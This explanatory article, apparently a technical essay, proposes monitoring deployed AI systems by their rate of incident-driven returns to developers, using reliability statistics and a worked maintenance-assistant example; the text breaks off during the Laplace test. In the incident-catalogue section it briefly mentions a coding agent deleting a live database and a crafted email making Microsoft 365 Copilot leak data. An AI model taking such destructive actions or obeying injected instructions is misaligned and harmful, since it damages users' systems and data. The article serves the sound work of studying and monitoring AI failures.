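# Monitoring deployed AI systems by how often incidents send them back to their developers

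## What repeated returns to the developer can reveal

A deployed AI system can get worse without any visible error. A chatbot or classifier may keep running while its share of wrong answers rises. To notice this, developers have to keep measuring the system after release, which is called post-deployment monitoring. One measure is how often incidents send the system back to them, sometimes for a fault they thought they had repaired. Hospitals track readmission rates for much the same reason, and these are the closest precedent.

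A raw count of how often incidents send a system back to its developer is easy to misread. The count can rise while the system improves because many more people have started using it. It can also fall because users have stopped reporting problems, even though the system is getting worse. Interpreting the count is mostly a matter of working out whether a change reflects the system itself or how much people use it and report problems.

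### From release to a second return

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts to AI the methods engineers use to estimate how often machines fail and why. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician acts on it, although no single component appears to have failed. Suppose a company sells repair workshops such an assistant. This section follows the assistant through its first six months.

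The assistant goes into use in January. In March it gives a technician an outdated torque setting for a pump, and a colleague spots the mistake before the pump goes back into service. This is an *incident*, an event in use in which the system caused harm, could have caused it, or failed at its stated function. The workshop reports it, and two of the developer's engineers drop their planned work to investigate. Their investigation is a *return*, an occasion when an incident makes developers do unplanned work on a released system. Scheduled upgrades and complaints that nobody acts on are not returns.

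The engineers find that the document index still contains the old manual. They delete it and add an instruction to prefer the latest revision. Both changes are *repairs*, meaning any change intended to stop an incident from happening again. Retraining, a new prompt, a narrower permission or a rollback to an earlier version would also count. Pan and colleagues use the word just as broadly, and propose treating every change that a self-modifying system retains as a repair with its own version number.

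The company releases the repaired assistant in April. In June another workshop reports an outdated procedure, this time for a valve, and the engineers start work on the assistant again. A further return after a repair is a *recurrence*. If the old manual remained in a second copy of the index, this is a *same-cause recurrence*, caused by the fault the engineers had tried to repair. If instead a supplier renamed its document fields in May, so that the assistant can no longer read revision dates, the same symptom has a new cause.

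The renamed fields would be a case of *degradation*, a lasting rise in the chance of failure on the same kind of work. The assistant now fails on requests it used to handle, even though nobody changed the model. An incomplete repair, by contrast, may leave the chance of failure where it was at release, but the June report would look the same in both cases.

Two returns in six months also mean little without a measure of *exposure*, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring it in miles, task-hours or tool calls (instances of an AI system using other software), depending on the system. Dividing returns by exposure gives the *return rate*. If the assistant answered 20,000 requests in the first quarter and 80,000 in the second, with one return in each, its return rate fell from 5 to 1.25 per 100,000 requests. Two returns are too few to establish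 a trend, but the example shows that the rate can fall while the count stays the same. Pan and colleagues complain that field records of AI failures rarely include exposure. When they have incident narratives without exposure data, they use them to classify causes and decline to calculate rates.

### Why developers need an indirect signal

It is hard to detect degradation directly, by calculating the system's accuracy each month, because nobody has the correct answer (the "label" or "ground truth") for most live cases. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, consider models that predict diagnoses and clinical risks, and describe labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If a model predicts whether a patient will become ill within five years, it can take up to five years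 to find out whether the prediction was right.

Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check whether the prediction was correct. For example, a bank that blocks a payment as fraudulent may never learn whether the payment was honest. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) list this among the reasons ground truth is hard to get. Fifteen of their sources report the problem and eight offer some way of addressing it, usually by using a proxy for the ground truth.

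Conventional software monitoring covers response times, outages and error messages, and a system can do well on all of these while its answers get worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 public incidents with verifiable records and classifies 19 of them, or 53 per cent, as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The collection consists of incidents with documented harm, so the 53 per cent figure does not apply to AI failures in general. The way people discovered the silent incidents is more informative than their share, because audits and complaints also trigger returns to the developer.

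### Three signals compared

Developers who don't have the correct answer for every output can look for shifts in the inputs, get correct answers for a sample of outputs and check those, or track how often incidents send the system back to them.

| Signal | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the inputs | Stored inputs from a reference period and from recent use; no labels | Changes in which answer is correct; whether a shift does any harm |
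| Checks on labelled samples | Correct answers or expert judgements for some live cases | Rare failures; decline in small groups of cases; recent decline, if labels come late |
| Returns | A record of incidents and of the work they caused; a measure of exposure | Failures that nobody notices or reports; decline that has not yet led to incidents |

A test for shifted inputs compares a sample from a reference period with one from recent use to check whether both could have come from the same distribution (the hypothesis *p*₀ = *p*₁, in the notation of Dolin and colleagues). Software can easily run this test every day. However, it misses what Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the relation between an input and its correct answer has changed. For example, if manufacturers revise their procedures, technicians might ask the maintenance assistant the same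 questions in June as in February, but the right answers would be different. The test can also raise a false alarm, such as when a new workshop with unfamiliar pumps shifts the inputs but the assistant still serves it well.

Labelled samples come closest to measuring degradation itself. Dolin and colleagues use them to compare performance before and after, *M*₀ and *M*₁, and test the hypothesis *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is the largest drop the application can tolerate. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that performance has fallen by more than *τ*. Labelling takes experts' time, and an average may still hide a decline in one group of patients. Developers can have another language model grade the answers instead, but Naveed and colleagues caution that such grades remain a proxy for what users or experts would conclude.

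Rare failures are harder to detect by sampling. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 requests, experts who check 500 randomly chosen answers have about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one such failure. If the failure rate triples, the chance is still only 14 per cent.

Any use of the system can lead to a return. Over two million requests, the same system produces about 200 dangerous failures, and if one in twenty leads to a return, the developers see about ten. If the failure rate triples, they see about thirty. They don't need to label the other requests, and someone outside the monitoring team has already judged each incident worth reporting. But returns depend on people reporting failures, and a technician who trusts a wrong answer without consequence reports nothing. Returns also lag behind the decline that causes them, and a system with little use may produce too few to interpret.

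It therefore makes sense to use returns alongside the other two signals. Input shifts can give early warning. A rise in returns can help experts focus their limited time on the kind of work where problems have appeared, and a labelled sample of that work can show whether the system is really doing worse.

### What developers monitor now

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out the state of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the document in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in 2025 with government and outside experts and reviewed 87 papers. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

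- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides consistent service;
- human factors, or whether it is transparent to people and of high quality;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts, or whether it promotes human flourishing.

Returns bear most directly on functionality, though an incident in any of the six categories can send a system back to its developers.

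Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". The difficulties they list under functionality seem to support using some indirect signal, since good ground-truth data are missing, drift is hard to detect, teams lack baselines and thresholds, and tracking performance over long periods takes effort. But any count of returns depends on incident reporting, which was no more settled. Workshop participants were unsure where to report what, and saw few incentives to report at all. One objected that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These are practitioners' accounts, and Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method.

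The review by Naveed and colleagues extends further into 2026 and shows how few monitoring approaches have been tested in real use. Of its 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of those include no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and only nine report a test on a live production system. The evidence on generative AI is even thinner, because two thirds of the 50 sources that cover it are the websites of monitoring tools.

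Naveed and colleagues also sort monitors' input data into eleven kinds, including model predictions, labels, infrastructure measurements, human feedback and records of user activity. Counts of incidents or returns are not among them. They mention recurrence only in their recommendations for future work, as one of several things to measure after a corrective action, along with recovery time and unintended effects elsewhere. This is narrower than tracking a system's return rate over months, because it measures only whether a particular repair lasted.

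Returns might also be worth adding because current tools, according to the same review, are far better at detecting problems than at explaining them. The difficulty of isolating root causes appears in 31 sources, more than any other challenge. A return by definition involves developers working on the system, so if they record what they find, each return provides data on causes as well as frequency.

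Some related work counts repeated events in AI systems. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses the rate of disengagements in autonomous vehicles as a proxy for the reliability of their AI. A disengagement occurs when the system or the backup driver decides that the driver must take over, and it need not create any work for the developers. *TSGuard* (2025) analyses about 1,300 incidents from a year of AI workloads in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It reports 8.78 incidents per distinct fault type for graphics processors, 3.15 for networking and 2.34 for system software, so the same types of fault did recur. However, these ratios don't account for how much the systems were used, and the incidents concern the infrastructure rather than the quality of a model's answers.

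No published study appears to have tested, across a range of AI systems, whether return rates rise when the systems degrade. The method combines techniques that have a track record in other fields. It takes models of machines that fail, are repaired and fail again from reliability engineering, and ways to compare event rates between populations that differ in size and make-up from epidemiology. It also draws on experience in hospital quality measurement with using a return rate as a sign of poor care.

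### Why a count can rise

The expected number of returns in a period is a product of four quantities:

expected returns = *E* × *p* × *r* × *d*

*E* is exposure, and *p* is the chance of an incident per unit of use. The *reporting probability*, *r*, is the chance that an incident is noticed, is reported and reaches the developers, and *d* is the chance that they then do unplanned work on the system. Suppose a system handles a million requests and has one incident per 10,000 requests. If the reporting probability is 0.4 and the developers work on half of the incidents that reach them, they should expect 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 returns.

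The chance of an incident is an average over different kinds of work. If routine requests cause 0.5 incidents per 10,000, hard ones cause 5.5, and 10 per cent of requests are hard, the average is one incident per 10,000. The system's *case mix* is the proportions of easy and hard, or low-stakes and high-stakes, work it does.

Now let the count double to 40 in the next quarter. At least six explanations are available.

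| Explanation | What has changed | What can separate it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation | *p* has doubled on the same kinds of work | Repeating the same tasks, or labelling comparable samples, after ruling out the other explanations |
| A failed repair | One fault accounts for several returns | Finding the cause of each return and rerunning the cases that failed |
| More use | *E* has doubled | Dividing returns by exposure |
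| Harder work | Hard requests have gone from 10 to 30 per cent | Risk adjustment, which compares returns with the number expected for that exposure and case mix |
| Better reporting | *r* has gone from 0.4 to 0.8 | An independent estimate of how many incidents go unreported |
| A lower bar for escalation | *d* has gone from 0.5 to 1 | A fixed written rule for what counts as a return |

A failed repair can raise the number of returns even if the system fails no more often than before. While a fault is under investigation, new reports of it are added to the open case. Once the engineers have declared it repaired, the next report counts as a new return. A team that closes cases too early will therefore record more returns than a slower team with the same system.

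Several of these changes can happen at once, and one can mask another. If the chance of an incident rises by half while the reporting probability halves, expected returns fall from 20 to 15, and the system looks better than it is. If the chance of an incident falls by a quarter while use doubles, expected returns rise from 20 to 30.

More use is the easiest explanation for a rise in returns to check, provided that someone has logged how much the system was used. Checking whether the work got harder takes more effort, because developers have to classify requests by difficulty and stakes. If the classification misses what made the new work hard, part of the rise will remain unexplained. Investigators find failed repairs by examining individual cases.

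Data on returns cannot show whether incidents have become more common or users have become more likely to report them. Returns and exposure together determine only the product *p* × *r* × *d*, so a system that fails twice as often produces the same numbers as one whose users report twice the share of incidents, however long the series runs. To tell the two apart, developers need information from outside the reporting channel, such as an audit that searches a random sample of use for incidents, reported or not. Without it, a rise that remains after adjustment for exposure and case mix shows only that more incidents happened or that a larger share of them reached the developer. Developers can, however, largely hold the bar for escalation steady by deciding what counts as a return before they start counting.

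## Defining a return and keeping the record

Before they start counting, developers have to decide what belongs to the system, which events matter enough to record, and how long after a repair a new failure still counts against that repair. They have no standard to copy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions and reporting schemes of regulators, international bodies and incident databases and finds them inconsistent. It leaves open whether a repeated failure is one incident or several. Two teams with identical systems could therefore report very different numbers, and so could one team that changed its rules mid-year.

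### What belongs to the system

Pan and colleagues describe a deployed AI system as a model combined with data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. This broad definition suits a count of returns because users depend on all of these parts. The maintenance assistant's outdated torque setting came from its document index, so a developer who counted only faults in the language model would have recorded no return. For this count, the system should include the model, its prompt, its tools and permissions, and the data it draws on.

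A system with so many parts changes often, and each combination of parts needs its own version number. A new prompt creates a new version, just as a new model does, because test results for the old combination may no longer hold. If an outside company supplies the model and updates it without notice, the developer can at least record the date and any version label the supplier gives.

It is harder to decide whether hosting failures should count as returns. In 2023, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, narrowed its measure of recovery time to failures that follow a change to the software. Its earlier definitions had not separated these from failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage. There is a good argument for excluding outside causes from returns too, since an outage doesn't reflect the quality of the system's answers. But an assistant that a technician can't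 reach has failed at its stated function, and a team allowed to leave out "external" failures could easily shrink its count. It seems best to count an outage as a return if the developers had to work on the system, label it as a hosting failure, and publish totals with and without such cases.

Developers also need a rule for a system with many customers. If 50 workshops share one document index, a single repair fixes the assistant for all of them, so it makes sense to treat the shared assistant as one system. If each workshop has its own copy and its own documents, a fault may need 50 separate repairs, so each copy should have its own count.

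### Which events count, and how serious they are

Official definitions of an AI incident are mostly too narrow for counting returns. Sidhu and colleagues point out that both the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act tie the term to harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. Counts of returns should include them too, because the fault behind the assistant's wrong torque setting would have been the same if the pump had failed. Including near misses also adds cases to counts that are often small.

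Demonstrations by security researchers need a separate label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. It classifies the reported deletion of a live database by a coding agent on the Replit platform in July 2025 as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The catalogue lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Such findings may well require engineers to do more work on a system, but they reflect researchers' interest in it rather than failures in use. Including them in the main count would make a well-studied system look unreliable.

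Pan and colleagues count a refusal as reliable behaviour when the system lacks the information it needs and either declines to answer or passes the question to a person. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure. Few users would notice such a failure, so a developer who counts them will find most by reading logs, and the total will depend on how many logs the team reads.

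Each incident then needs a severity level. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud provider that ranks incidents from 0, the most severe, to 4. For the maintenance assistant, level 0 might mean an injury and level 4 an answer in the wrong format. Developers should record both what happened and what could plausibly have happened, or a near miss will look trivial. They should also report each level separately. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents do little damage while a few are catastrophic, so a falling total could hide a rise in the worst cases. The least severe level that counts as a return has to stay fixed.

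### Planned updates

Scheduled upgrades are not returns, but a team can put the repair for an incident into its next scheduled release, so the rule should depend on what started the work. An incident that makes engineers drop their planned tasks to investigate counts as a return, even if they release the repair with the monthly upgrade or find nothing to repair.

Software teams already use a related measure called "rework rate", which DORA added to its metrics in 2024. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* (2026) describes it as the share of a team's delivery work spent on unplanned fixes to things the team had considered complete. The CD Foundation, an industry body for software delivery, defines it more narrowly as the ratio of unplanned deployments caused by a problem in live use. Like a count of returns, both definitions leave out planned updates.

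However, rework rate is a share of deployments, so a team can lower it by making more planned ones. With four unplanned deployments and one planned one, 80 per cent of the team's deployments are rework. With the same four and 12 planned ones, the figure is 25 per cent, although users have seen the same number of failures. A return rate divides by use of the system, so releasing more often does not improve it.

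### When the clock starts

Reporting schemes are vague about the dates of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's template has fields for start, detection and end dates but doesn't formally define them. The end date could be the day the developers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

A return belongs to the month or quarter in which engineers began the unplanned work. For recurrences, two other dates matter more: when the repair reached users and when the next incident happened. The interval should start when the repair reaches users, which can be long after engineers finish it. Zhang and colleagues give this delay as one reason faults repeat in cloud services, because it can take weeks or months to build a fix into a product or get customers to install it. A failure during that time does not show that the repair was ineffective.

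The date of the report can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developers release a repair on 10 April and a workshop writes on 2 May about a wrong answer from March. The complaint belongs with the original case because the failure came before the repair. If a repair reaches a tenth of users first, the clock should start separately for each group, and the record should show which version produced the failure.

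### How long to watch a repair

Developers of AI systems appear to have no agreed period after which they can call a repair successful. They can set the period in days or in number of requests.

A window measured in days is easy to explain and needs no record of use. It also gives users time to notice and report a failure, and it suits causes that follow the calendar, such as a supplier revising its manuals every quarter. Its weakness is that a system may be used heavily or hardly at all in 30 days.

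Suppose a fault appears once in 50,000 requests and the attempted repair had no effect. A system with 1,000 requests a day will handle 30,000 in 30 days, and the chance that the fault appears is about 45 per cent, so the useless repair will look successful more often than not. A system with 100,000 requests a day will handle three million in the same period, and the fault will appear about 60 times. With a window of 150,000 requests instead of 30 days, each system has about a 95 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once.

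If the window for counting returns is 150,000 requests, a system that handles 100,000 a day gets through it in a day and a half, probably before anyone has reported a problem. A system that handles 1,000 a day takes 150 days, and by then the engineers may have changed much else. Requests also vary in size, from a short question to an hour of work by an agent. Automated tests and repeated attempts can use up the window without giving the fault much chance to appear.

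A sensible compromise is to keep the window open until the system has passed both a minimum number of days and a minimum number of requests. With minimums of 30 days and 150,000 requests, developers would monitor the busy system for 30 days and the quiet one for 150. Where the logs allow it, they should count only requests that could have triggered the fault, because questions about pumps would not reveal whether a repair to the valve manuals had worked.

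Overlapping repairs also complicate any window. If a team repairs something every week, almost every return will follow some repair within 30 days, so there will be almost as many recurrences as returns. Same-cause recurrences are better evidence of whether repairs last, but counting them requires a diagnosis, which takes time and may be wrong.

### Linking repeats

A new ticket may describe an event the developers already know about, a fault they are still working on, or a fault they thought they had fixed.

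| What the new ticket describes | How to recognise it | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| The same event (a duplicate report) | Same request, output or time and place | Add it to the existing ticket; no new return |
| Another incident from a fault still under repair | Same cause, and the repair has not reached this user | Record another incident; no new return |
| The same symptom after a repair | Similar failure, but a different or unknown cause | A new return, and a recurrence if it falls within the window |
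| The same cause after a repair | Investigation finds the repaired fault again | A new return, and a same-cause recurrence if it falls within the window |

Software can suggest links between records, but people should confirm them. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and looked for shared identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed link and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. The catalogue preserves each decision, so anyone who disagrees with one can undo it and recount. Developers could do the same with their tickets by linking duplicates instead of deleting them.

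Similar wording alone is weak evidence of a shared cause. Zhang and colleagues assembled 101,308 incidents from more than a thousand cloud services between January 2021 and September 2022. They converted each incident's title and a shortened description into numbers that represent their meaning, then searched for the closest earlier incident. For 18.8 per cent of incidents, the best match scored above 0.8 for relevance. For 10.7 per cent, the best match scored below 0.2, and the researchers considered these incidents entirely new. About 70 per cent fell in between, where a similarity score is little help in deciding whether a failure is a repeat.

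These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they describe cloud services in general. They measure how similar the descriptions of symptoms are, so two incidents with a high score may have had different causes. *TSGuard* has more recent counts of incidents in AI workloads, grouped by type of fault. Sharing a fault type is closer to sharing a cause, but a new fault can be of the same type as an earlier one.

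Incidents can also spread from one service to another. When incident owners at the cloud provider rated GPT-4's suggested causes, most of the lowest scores were for incidents that another incident had caused. One owner doubted that a failure in a dependency should count as a normal case for the service that relied on it. Linking such an incident to the one that caused it lets developers keep both records without attributing the fault to both services.

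If the cause is unknown, it should be recorded as unknown. The developers can then report a range. The minimum counts only recurrences confirmed to have the same cause, and the maximum also counts the unexplained ones.

### FRACAS and the fields of a record

Reliability engineers keep this kind of record in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. The US Department of Defense set uniform requirements for one in *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action System* (1985), which it replaced with a handbook, *MIL-HDBK-2155* (1995). The handbook covers reporting, analysis, verification, corrective action and closing the report. These steps form a loop because each new report can be compared with the closed ones.

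Through reporting and analysis, the engineers trace the assistant's wrong torque setting to the old manual. They also verify the failure by sending the same request to the same version. A language model may answer differently each time, so they might have to send the request many times before the failure appears again. If it never does, the record should be marked "not reproduced" and kept available for comparison, and their work still counts as a return. They then make the repair, note the new version number and close the report once they have evidence that the repair works.

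The Department of Defense handbook requires standard forms and a record of repair work and times. It also calls for coordination with configuration management, which tracks the version of each part in use. This tracking is essential for an AI system because a change to a prompt or a document index leaves no visible trace.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identifier and links | A permanent number; links to duplicates, earlier returns and responsible incidents |
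| Dates | When the incident happened, when someone noticed and reported it, when work began, when the repair reached users |
| Source | User, automated monitor, audit or researcher |
| Version | Model, prompt, tools, permissions and data in use at the time |
| Exposure | A reference to the log of use for that version and kind of work |
| Severity | Actual and plausible harm, on a fixed scale |
| Symptom | What the system did, without a theory of why |
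| Cause | The fault, marked as confirmed, suspected or unknown, with the evidence |
| Repair | What changed, in which version, and how the engineers checked it |
| Counting decision | Return or not, recurrence or not, and the rule that applied |

The source field matters because automated monitors miss many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

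Much of this information arrives late. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that links initial, follow-up and final reports under one identifier and lets reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown. A developer could keep its records the same way and date each revision. Otherwise, readers may later mistake a first-day guess about the cause for a finding.

To measure exposure, developers need a log separate from the incident records, because most use of a system produces no incident. The log should show how many requests each version handled each day, preferably by kind of work. It can hold these totals without the content of anyone's requests. Investigating an incident, however, requires the inputs and outputs that led to it. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less data protects privacy but makes failures harder to trace.

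### What a catalogue without exposure can show

The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, records incidents carefully but has no exposure data. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. Each of the 487 records has a source and a supporting quotation. The researchers left out another 52 leads because they could not retrieve the evidence for them.

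One curator made or settled the initial labels, which cover how the event became public, whether the agent acted or was the target, and whether anyone suffered harm. A second person then checked every record with the existing labels visible, so the check could catch mistakes but not measure how often two people working independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives the company an interest in how the catalogue presents the agents' failures.

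The catalogue shows that certain kinds of failure have happened, but not how often they happen. Suppose it contained 40 incidents with coding agents and 10 with browser agents. If people used coding agents ten times as much, and incidents of both kinds were equally likely to become public, coding agents would have fewer incidents per use. The catalogue doesn't record how much each kind of agent was used or what share of incidents became public.

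Even proportions within the catalogue are hard to interpret. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8 per cent of those involving assistants led to actual harm, compared with 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems. This difference may reflect what researchers chose to study, rather than the effect of autonomy. Security disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. Removing the ten largest sources also raises the share of harmful incidents among all the agent records from 24 to 40 per cent.

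### Eight tickets, counted

Suppose the company behind the maintenance assistant receives eight tickets between July and September, during which the assistant handles 120,000 requests.

| Ticket | Opened | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 July | The assistant gives a torque setting in the wrong unit. Engineers replace a faulty conversion tool; the repair reaches users on 10 July | Return |
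| 2 | 4 July | The technician's manager reports the same answer | Duplicate of ticket 1 |
| 3 | 15 July | The team installs a scheduled model upgrade | Planned update |
| 4 | 22 July | A data centre outage makes the assistant unavailable. Engineers move it to another host | Return (hosting) |
| 5 | 5 August | The assistant omits a safety step because its prompt demands short answers. A new prompt reaches users on 12 August | Return |
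| 6 | 6 August | An automated check flags the answer in ticket 5 | Duplicate of ticket 5 |
| 7 | 20 August | The assistant recommends a discontinued seal. Engineers restore an earlier set of tools with a working parts search; it reaches users on 27 August | Return |
| 8 | 9 September | The assistant gives a torque setting in the wrong unit again. The earlier set of tools included the faulty converter | Return; same-cause recurrence |

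The eight tickets contain five returns, or four if the company excludes outages. Per 100,000 requests, that is 6.7 tickets, 4.2 returns with the outage and 3.3 without it. All three figures describe the same quarter, so a company that switched from one to another could report a large improvement without changing the assistant.

All four returns after the first came within 30 days of some repair, so a simple count gives four recurrences. Only ticket 8 was a same-cause recurrence, and it came 61 days after the original repair, so a 30-day window would have missed it. With the combined minimum of at least 30 days and at least 150,000 requests, the window would have stayed open for about 115 days at this level of use and included ticket 8.

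The version field connects ticket 8 to ticket 1. The engineers' July repair worked until their repair for ticket 7 undid it. Without a record of which tools were in use, they might have treated the second unit error as a new fault or concluded that the July repair had never worked.

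## Estimating how often a system comes back

The simplest summary of such records is the share of releases that come back within a fixed period. If a company makes 20 releases in a year and incidents send six of them back within 30 days, the share is 30 per cent.

This figure discards most of the record. Suppose six of the next year's 20 releases also come back, but three times each. The company now has 18 returns instead of six, yet the share is still 30 per cent. A release that fails on day 2 counts the same as one that fails on day 29, while one that fails on day 31 counts as a success. A ten-day-old release that hasn't failed can't be classified yet, because nobody knows whether it will last the month.

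These problems arise because the share counts at most one failure per release. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a NIST handbook chapter, reserves the term "failure rate" for the first failures of parts that nobody repairs. For systems that people repair and put back into use, it uses the rate at which failures occur over operating time, and a return rate is a measure of this kind.

### Returns per copy

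A better summary records every return and how much the system had been used by then. Suppose each workshop has its own copy of the maintenance assistant. The *mean cumulative number of returns* at 100,000 requests is the average number of returns a copy has had by the time it has handled 100,000 requests. Four copies are enough to show the calculation.

| Copy | Requests observed | Status | Returns at |
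|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | Still in use | 40,000 and 120,000 |
| B | 200,000 | Still in use | 90,000 |
| C | 100,000 | Still in use, installed later | None |
| D | 60,000 | Withdrawn when the workshop closed | 30,000 |

Each return adds one divided by the number of copies still under observation at that exposure. All four copies had reached 40,000 requests, so D's return and A's first return add a quarter each. D was no longer under observation at 90,000, so B's return adds a third. Only A and B reached 120,000, so A's second return adds a half. The total is 1.33 returns per copy at 200,000 requests.

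Dividing four returns by four copies would give 1.0, which is too low because it assumes that C and D handled 200,000 requests without further returns. Statisticians call records like theirs *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before the end of the period of interest. The method uses such records for as long as they last and then drops them. As a result, the right-hand end of the curve often depends on very few copies, here only two.

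The method also assumes that copies that leave are no more likely to fail than those that stay. A workshop closing doesn't violate this assumption. But if customers tend to drop the copies that fail most, the remaining copies are more reliable than average, and the curve flattens even though no copy has improved. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, notes that standard formulas allow the end of observation to depend on the recorded past, but that many applications need to allow for more. A customer who cancels because of failures it never reported would be such a case.

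NIST suggests plotting a system's cumulative failures against its age. A straight line means no obvious trend, an upward bend indicates degradation, and a downward bend indicates improvement. However, NIST also cautions that people tend to see trends that are not there. To judge whether a bend is more than chance, developers need a model of what chance alone would produce.

### A constant rate

The usual starting point is a *Poisson process* with a constant rate, λ. It assumes that returns occur independently and that the chance of one in the next thousand requests is always the same. The expected number of returns in *t* requests is λ*t*, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. If the rate is one per 100,000 requests, a stretch of 100,000 has no returns 37 per cent of the time, one return 37 per cent of the time, two 18 per cent and three or more 8 per cent.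 A team that reviews twelve such stretches can therefore expect about one to have three or more returns, which may look alarming even if the rate hasn't changed.

Under the same model, a rate estimated from only a few returns is imprecise. Five returns in 600,000 requests give an estimate of 0.83 per 100,000, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 1.9, a roughly sevenfold range.

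Having few returns to count also makes it hard to set a pass mark for a trial. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the consumer's risk, that an unreliable product passes, from the producer's risk, that a reliable one fails. Suppose a company accepts a new version of its assistant if it has at most two returns in 200,000 requests. A version with a true rate of 2 per 100,000 would pass 24 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 per 100,000 would fail 32 per cent of the time. A longer trial reduces both risks.

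If the rate is constant, ten copies with 10,000 requests each provide the same information as one copy with 100,000, so a company with many lightly used copies can pool their data. This equivalence fails if the rate changes with use, because the ten copies provide no information about how a copy behaves after its first 10,000 requests.

Zheng and colleagues use a constant rate when they assume the system doesn't improve during a test, and a changing rate when developers update it during the test. For a deployed AI system, a lack of updates isn't enough reason to assume a constant rate. In the earlier example, the assistant's failure rate rose when the supplier renamed its document fields, even though the assistant's developers had changed nothing.

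### A rate that changes with use

A *nonhomogeneous* Poisson process keeps the assumption of independent returns but lets the rate depend on how much the system has handled so far. The expected number of returns between two points is the area under the rate curve between them. Engineers often give that curve a power-law form. If *M*(*t*) is the expected number of returns after *t* requests, then

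*M*(*t*) = *a* × *t*ᵝ

and the rate at that point is *a* × β × *t*ᵝ⁻¹. With β equal to 1, the rate is constant. With β above 1 the rate rises, which means the system is deteriorating, and with β below 1 it falls. Doubling the exposure multiplies expected returns by 2ᵝ, which is 2 for a constant rate, 2.8 if β is 1.48 and 1.4 if β is 0.5.

NIST's notation for this formula differs from the notation used here. NIST's *NHPP power law* writes the exponent as *b* and uses β for 1 − *b*, so a larger β there means faster improvement. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, 1 − *b* is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 when manufacturers test a product and repair its faults, so the exponent would be between 0.4 and 0.7.

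Repaired systems tend to improve quickly at first because faults that cause frequent failures usually show up early. Removing one of these faults prevents more failures than removing a rare one. The US National Academies describe this improvement as a series of steps, with the larger gains in the earlier tests.

The power law is a smooth curve fitted through those steps. It may poorly describe an AI system whose return rate jumps whenever developers release a new version or a supplier changes its data. If the dates of such changes are known, a separate constant rate for each version would be easier to interpret, but there may be only one or two returns from which to estimate each rate.

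A single curve can also hide opposite trends. Returns caused by outdated documents could rise while returns caused by faulty tools fall, leaving the total flat. Lindqvist describes models that record each event's type and give each type its own rate, with the rates adding up to the total.

### Five returns that look like a trend

Suppose an assistant is sent back to its developers after 100, 250, 400, 480 and 550 thousand requests, and they analyse the record at 600 thousand. Two of the returns came in the first 300 thousand requests and three in the next 300 thousand. The last two gaps, of 80 and 70 thousand requests, are the shortest, so the assistant seems to be getting worse.

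For a period that ends at a fixed exposure *T*, the standard (maximum likelihood) estimate of β is the number of returns divided by the sum of ln(*T*/*tᵢ*), where *tᵢ* is the exposure at each return:

β = 5 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 2.4 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.25 + ln 1.09) = 5 ÷ 3.38 ≈ 1.48

Taken at face value, this means the return rate more than doubled, from about 0.5 per 100,000 requests at the first return to 1.2 at the end.

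The formula tends to overstate β when there are few events. NIST recommends a corrected version that replaces the 5 with a 4, which lowers the estimate to 1.18. The 90 per cent confidence interval for β is also wide, running from about 0.6 to 2.7, so the data are compatible with both clear improvement and rapid deterioration.

The *Laplace test* asks directly whether the returns come late in the period. If the rate were constant, they would be scattered evenly, and their average position would be close to the middle. The test divides the distance from the middle by the amount that chance would typically produce:

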